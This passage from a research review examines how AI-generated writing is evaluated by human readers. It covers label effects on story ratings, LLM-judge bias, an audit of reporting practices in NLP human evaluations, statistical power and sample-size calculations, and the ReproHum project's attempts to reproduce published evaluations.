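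In other experiments, readers rate the same text under different labels. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people a story by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the rest knew ChatGPT had. The second group rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, which puts their average at about the 39th percentile of the first group's ratings. Yet they offered as much money and work to read the ending as the first group. Even the people who said they would pay more for human writing did not.

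The effect of an AI label on ratings is small enough for a modest study to miss. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people rated one of two very short stories by Claude on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and none of these differences was significant. The gap between the two labels was 0.14 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.31, which is compatible both with no effect and with the effect Abel and Johnson found. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found a meaningful effect on emotional first-person poems but not on short stories. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people and reports a consistent penalty for creative writing.

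*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that ratings of the same text often varied more when raters were told about the writer's use of AI.

Judges may still guess which texts a machine wrote when the texts are unlabeled. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to a machine. They recorded these guesses after answering the 14 questions, but they may well have suspected a machine earlier and marked those stories down. Researchers can ask judges to guess at the end, as this study did, and check whether any preference for professional prose also holds among judges who guessed wrong.

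### Whole stories and newer models

The experts cited above judged prose from 2023 and 2024 models, and the passages in the larger study were under two pages long. Several comparisons from 2026 use longer texts or newer models, but each lacks something the earlier studies had.

Readers found AI stories more engaging than human ones in an experiment at Villanova University, which had 1,682 readers but only six stories. According to The Beijing News (新京报, 2026), three were human stories and three were AI versions of the same stories. Because the AI started from finished human stories, the result provides little evidence about its ability to invent one.

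In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people judged human and AI stories blind on 11 aspects of creativity. The AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, with no significant difference on the other nine. An LLM judge scoring the same stories was strongly biased towards the AI ones.

Automatic measures can disagree about whether model or human stories are better. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) describes a popular automatic benchmark that gave stories by leading models 81 to 84 points and human stories, including some from *The New Yorker*, 44 to 78. The researchers also measured how unpredictable stories remained in their later stages, and *New Yorker* stories scored 0.61 while the models' stories scored 0.22. Unpredictability is only one virtue in a story, but a benchmark that ranks leading models above *The New Yorker*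 may be rewarding polish that literary readers care little about.

Translation is the easiest way to match content over a long text, because both versions have to tell the same story. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 people who read 12 to 120 books a year compared AI translations of long book excerpts with the published human translations. They judged each excerpt as a whole and, after a day's break, piece by piece, giving 30 comparisons of whole excerpts and 772 of pieces. They preferred the human translations. But a translator doesn't have to invent or sustain a plot, so the result can't establish how well models write novels.

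### Three claims that need different evidence

The easiest claim to support is that readers in a particular study preferred the model's text, and it applies only to the texts they read. Supporting it requires blind judging, random order, a stated question and a description of the readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues meet this standard, as do Haverals and Martin in their unlabelled condition.

Researchers who claim that a model writes as well as a particular group of writers are generalising to texts that nobody has judged yet. Adding readers doesn't do much to support that generalisation. If each of three story pairs were a coin toss, a model no better than the writers would win all three one time in eight, whether 20 or 1,682 people read them. The study needs many briefs, several writers, and several outputs per brief that haven't been selected for quality. Its statistics must account for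 variation among texts and writers as well as readers.

Showing that a model writes as well as professionals is harder than showing that it writes better or worse, because a study that finds no significant difference may just be too small. Researchers should decide in advance how close counts as equal, for example readers preferring the model's prose in 45% to 55% of comparisons. Estimating that percentage to within five points takes about 385 independent pairs, and the fine-tuning experiment had 90 pairs that were not fully independent.

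The model and professional texts must also have the same brief, length, source material and editing. A brief reconstructed from a finished human text favors that text, which already fits it. *RAVEL* reconstructed its briefs from professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and models from 2024 and 2025 beat the professional text in only 10.5% of blind comparisons. With fine-tuning, the model had the advantage in source material.

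By this standard, the fine-tuning experiment supports a narrow version of the claim. After training on an author's books and a final clean-up, GPT-4o imitated that author in a short passage at least as well as these 28 writers, according to most lay readers. The experts' judgments of style support the same conclusion, but their judgments of quality were too close to favor either side.

Showing that a model writes as well as people would take far more evidence. The comparison must specify which people, and those writers should work in their own voices, in several genres and at full length. It must also specify the readers, because lay readers judged the writing of prompted models in 2025 to be better than that of trained writers, while experts judged it much worse. No statistical method can decide which group is right.

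Such a claim also depends on how a model's texts read together, but every study above judged texts singly or in small groups, which hides the patterns a model repeats. Desai and colleagues had two leading models describe what sets each company's writing apart. According to these profiles, Claude's stories tend to end quietly and call back to their opening, and GPT's rely on aphorisms and clipped dialogue. Twenty stories with the same kind of quiet ending might each win a comparison, but someone who read them all would learn to predict the ending. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which plot elements also recurred across machine-written stories, while human plots were rarely recreated.

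Researchers could test for this by giving judges 20 stories from one model and 20 from one writer, since writers have habits too. To find out what would happen if a magazine replaced its contributors with a model, researchers could more fairly compare 20 stories from the model with one story each by 20 writers.

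## An audit of how published studies report their human evaluations

Many of the recalculations in earlier sections were possible only because the researchers had published detailed counts, standard deviations or tables of disagreements. Most papers report much less detail. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers disclose when they have people judge long machine-written texts.

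### Twenty things a paper can report

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used a keyword search and a majority vote of three language models to pick out 1,891 that seemed to study long-form generation and to include human evaluation. They sampled 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, discarded 72 that the models had misclassified and read the other 284 in full.

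For each paper, they checked 20 criteria for the first human evaluation it described. They were lenient, giving credit for any information at all on a point. These are the results for most of the criteria:

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Anything about who the annotators were | 71% |
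| A reason for the choice of qualities or procedure | 52% |
| Guidelines for annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Where the researchers recruited annotators | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| The annotation interface | 28% |
| Steps to ensure good annotation | 22% |
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 9% |
| A power calculation to justify the sample size | 0% |

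The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, and only five papers met more than 13. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study used 3 annotators and 170 items, though the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported agreement between annotators.

A low score doesn't prove that the work was poor, because a team may have trained its annotators carefully and left this out to save space. Some criteria also mix what researchers did with what they reported. Only 6% of papers mentioned filtering out bad annotations, but a team that had no reason to filter any got the same "no" as one that filtered some without saying so. A high score doesn't prove that the work was good either, since a paper gets full credit for describing its annotators even if they were its own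 authors, as in 13% of the papers that described them.

The audit's own coding was imperfect. After three weeks of training, three contributors coded five test papers. On yes/no questions, their answers agreed with those of the two lead authors 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Most of the 284 papers then had only one coder, although a lead author rechecked 105 of them.

The figures at the bottom of the table are probably the most reliable. If readers had wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, a criterion that no paper met would have scored 10%, so the 0% for power calculations means they made no such errors on that question. The figures near 50% are less certain. When Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer the same questions for 125 papers, it matched the human reader every time on power calculations and 94% of the time on statistics, but only 50% of the time on whether the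 paper gave guidelines. The model was given only selected sections, which may explain some of its mistakes.

The audit by Mei and colleagues contains two reporting slips of its own. Its appendix gives standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points for the shares near 50%, but with 284 papers the right figure is about 3 points, as a chart caption in the same paper implies. The second slip is in a model paragraph about their own study, which they include to show how briefly authors can report the essentials. It gives agreement on yes/no questions as 73% with a kappa of 0.54, which contradicts the figures above. The two numbers are also implausible together, because chance agreement on yes/no questions is normally at least 50%, and 73% agreement would then give a kappa of at most 0.46.

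### People as a check on LLM judges

Mei and colleagues report that human evaluation is declining among papers on long-form generation. Adding up their counts for each conference gives these totals:

| Year | Papers on long-form generation | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The share fell in 2025 because papers with human evaluation increased more slowly than papers on the subject as a whole. Their number still nearly doubled in two years, and they rose slightly as a share of all papers at these conferences, from 19% to 22%. All these counts come from sorting by language models, which were wrong about a fifth of the papers that people later read.

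About half of the 284 papers also used an LLM judge. In some of them, people scored the same qualities as the judge, which lets researchers test whether its scores can be trusted. At the EMNLP conference, the share of papers with this overlap rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. These figures don't show a steady trend, though Mei and colleagues describe this use as "on the rise". The figures also rely on labels from GPT-4o mini, which was right about 76% of the time on this question. If only about a quarter of papers had this overlap, a model could do that well by always answering "no".

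Annotators' mistakes matter more when their labels are used to validate an automatic judge. A researcher may validate the judge on a few hundred human labels and then let it score many thousands of texts. If the annotators preferred long answers or missed false statements, a judge with the same weakness will do better in the validation. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used people to validate a judge.

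### How many comparisons a study needs

Suppose readers prefer model A's stories to model B's 55% of the time. A study with few comparisons could easily find 50% or 60% by chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists. According to *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on machine translation, power depends on how large the true difference is, how much people's judgments vary and how many judgments the study collects.

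Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80% with a significance level of 5%. The number of independent comparisons needed to tell 55% from 50% is then:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5))² ≈ 783

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must be from 50% to count as significant, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With 783 comparisons, any result above about 53.5% is significant. If the true preference is 55%, about 80% of such studies will get a result above that threshold.

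The number rises steeply as the preference gets closer to even:

| True preference for A | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Power with 170 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | over 99% |
| 60% | 194 | 75% |
| 55% | 783 | 25% |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 8% |

A study with 170 comparisons, the median number of items in the audit, would therefore miss a 55% preference three times out of four. When it did detect the preference, it would overestimate it, because a significant result for A requires at least 98 of the 170 votes, or 57.6%. Even a study with 385 comparisons, enough to estimate a preference to within five points, would detect a 55% preference only half the time.

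Studies that use ratings can also be too small to detect small differences between systems. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of summarization, found that 100 summaries gave a statistical power of only about 0.20 for detecting such differences, and 500 gave about 0.50.

A small sample can be enough when the difference is large, as it was between *New Yorker* stories and those written by 2023 models. So studies without power calculations were not necessarily too small, but their findings of "no significant difference" are hard to interpret.

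Statistical analysis of human evaluations was also uncommon in older studies. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found only one power calculation among the human evaluations it surveyed from a 2019 conference. An earlier survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite found that 23% of papers analysed the significance of their human evaluation results. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 9% in the new audit, which counted standard errors, standard deviations and confidence intervals, not significance tests.

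### Why more readers cannot replace more texts

A researcher might try to reach 783 by having ten people judge each of 78 pairs of stories, but the resulting 780 judgments are not independent. If one pair contains model A's best story, most of the ten readers will choose A for the same reason. If all ten always agreed, the study would have only 78 separate results.

A standard formula estimates how many independent judgments such data are worth:

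effective number = total judgments / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of readers per pair, and r is the correlation between their choices on the same pair. For choices between two texts, r is close to Fleiss' kappa. If r is 0.4, the 780 judgments are equivalent to 780 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 170, independent judgments, and the study's power is back to 25%.

Adding more readers hardly helps. With 78 pairs and an r of 0.4, the effective number of judgments cannot exceed 78 / 0.4 = 195, however many people take part. High agreement is usually good, but it makes extra readers of the same texts less useful. The remedy is to have the models write more stories. One reader's judgments of different pairs can also be related, since that reader may always favour plain prose.

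### Trying to repeat published evaluations

Even a large study is hard to trust if nobody can run it again. The ReproHum project, which brought together about 20 laboratories, set out to repeat published human evaluations and find out what makes their results hold up. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how few candidates they found among papers from 2018 to 2022:

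| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched a search for "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Had a suitable human evaluation | 116 |
| Authors replied to emails | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information for a detailed check | 20 |
| At least one experiment had no important detail missing | 15 |

Most of the 61 papers excluded at the first step had no new human evaluation of a system's output. A few had evaluations that would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat or required specialists such as doctors. After that step, the main obstacle was missing information. Authors who replied but couldn't help had usually left the post, often as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files.

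In a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues estimated that other researchers could repeat just 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the original authors' help. The second figure is slightly generous, since 20 of 116 papers is 17%, and five of those 20 still had gaps. To check the first figure, the team examined 20 more papers chosen at random and found both the texts and the annotation form for only one. The sample is small, but the result fits the larger set of 116, where fewer than 5% were repeatable without help. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) still cites the 5% estimate, although the papers behind it are now at least four years old.

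### Mistakes that appeared on closer inspection

ReproHum chose six experiments to repeat first. As of 2023, the team had found flaws in five of them, and *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in all six. It doesn't name the original papers, partly because their authors had been unusually helpful in sharing files.

In one experiment, annotators marked factual errors, but the program that stored the marks kept only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted as having one. Another team's published script would have shown annotators one system's output twice and left out another's. The team said they introduced this mistake when they tidied up the code after the experiment, so their own results were unaffected, but anyone who followed the script would have run a different experiment.

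In another paper, the researchers inflated the agreement between their raters by deleting scores that differed from the others. Thomson and colleagues give a simplified example in which four people score a sentence 2, 2, 0 and 1 for fluency. The paper's rule treated the 0 as an outlier and removed it. The usual rule would have kept it, because it only removes scores that are three times as far from the middle as the paper's rule required.

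Seven experiments can't show how common such mistakes are, but there is no reason to think that researchers who didn't share their files made fewer. Thomson and colleagues cite a review of medical trials submitted to one journal, which found flaws in 44% of the trials where the editors could see each patient's data and in 2% of the others. A paper that discloses little can look better than one that discloses a lot, only because nobody can check it.

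### What happened when laboratories repeated the studies

In early results from the repeat studies that the companion paper reviewed, no experiment reproduced the original ranking of systems on every quality, though three rankings for single qualities did hold.

Results from 2025 are better. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight new attempts to repeat six experiments. This is how often each attempt put two systems in the same order as the original study:

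| Quality judged | Evaluators in the repeat | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 120 | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
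| Whether definitions contain factual errors | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight attempts reproduced the whole original order. The attempts were easier than full repeats because each covered one quality on one set of texts and the original authors had supplied detailed information. Most of the texts were short, so the table is only indirect evidence about stories and long answers.

Two groups of evaluators can give different scores even when they rank the systems in the same order. For readability, the original evaluators gave the three sets of questions and answers 4.71, 4.08 and 4.95 out of 5, while the new ones gave them 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38. A new system that scored 4.2 with the second group would look worse than the system with a published score of 4.71, even though the second group gave that one only 3.85. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare a new system's ratings with ones from an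 old paper.

The repeat did not reproduce the results of the factual check, in which evaluators could use the internet to decide whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors. In the original study, both evaluators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from the three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear differences between the systems disappeared. Belz and colleagues then gave the task to language models, whose figures of 25%, 35% and 85% put the systems in the original order. This makes the original result more plausible, but the models could have made the same mistake as the first two evaluators. The original study and the repeat each relied on two people, only one fewer than the median in Mei and colleagues' audit.

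Across repeats from 2023 to 2025, scores tended to vary less when a study had more evaluators, and less for comparisons than for direct ratings. Those two features often occurred together, so it is hard to tell which helped. The measure of variation also divides by the average score, which makes small counts look especially unstable. In one experiment, the variation was 12% for counts of supported facts but 85% for counts of contradicted ones, although the same people counted both.

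Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 round to be the last in the series.

### What the HEDS form asks for

Some of the ReproHum researchers have tried to prevent missing information with a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Belz and Thomson (2024) describe its latest version in *HEDS 3.0*. It has five parts:

- **Sources:** where to find the paper and the materials for the experiment.
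- **Systems:** what the programs take in, what they produce and in which languages.
- **Design:** how many texts people judged, how the researchers chose them and whether they did a power calculation. This part also asks who the evaluators were, what training and pay they got, and whether any of them knew or were the researchers.
- **Qualities:** the name and definition of each quality, the exact question that evaluators saw, the answer scale and the way the researchers turned answers into scores. Authors also report agreement between evaluators and, since version 3.0, how consistently the same evaluator judged a text twice.
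- **Ethics:** which committee approved the study, and whether it involved personal data.

Authors should ideally complete the form before the experiment starts. A written plan makes it harder to drop inconvenient annotators afterwards, as happened in some of the flawed studies. On the form, authors also match each quality to a standard name from the QCET taxonomy.

Even a completed form can omit important details. *Scarecrow* could answer the question about how it measured agreement with "Krippendorff's alpha" without explaining how it treated paragraphs with no marks, which may explain the puzzling results. Publishing the raw annotations would let readers find out.

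### The cost of writing it all down

All this takes time. Shimorina and Belz (2022), who developed the earlier versions of the form, called the overhead "substantial". Mei and colleagues acknowledge that teams testing a new version of a model every week may reasonably prefer to work faster.

Belz and Thomson reply that the form takes much less time after the first use, and that more rigorous and repeatable studies are worth the effort. They give no timings, so the first claim rests on their experience. Mei and colleagues ask only for a minimum level of detail whenever people judge the output, and argue that a single paragraph can hold most of it.

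Leaving out the details of an evaluation seems mainly to shift work to the researchers who try to repeat it. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 researchers in 2024. Of the 108 who had run a human evaluation in the past five years, 36 had tried to repeat one (the paper's text says two thirds, but its chart shows one third). Their most common problem, which 26 mentioned, was getting full details of the design. Among the 72 who had not tried, the most common reason was lack of time.

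In the same survey, 81% said they always or frequently took steps to make their published work reproducible. The question covered all kinds of research, but the contrast with the 5% estimate suggests that many authors overestimate how much they have shared. Conference checklists don't correct this, because authors fill them in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

The case for documentation is strongest for material that already exists. On the day of the experiment, researchers have the instructions, the annotation form, the texts and the raw answers, and can upload them quickly once they have removed the annotators' identities. ReproHum found that a few years later, even the researchers may no longer have these files.
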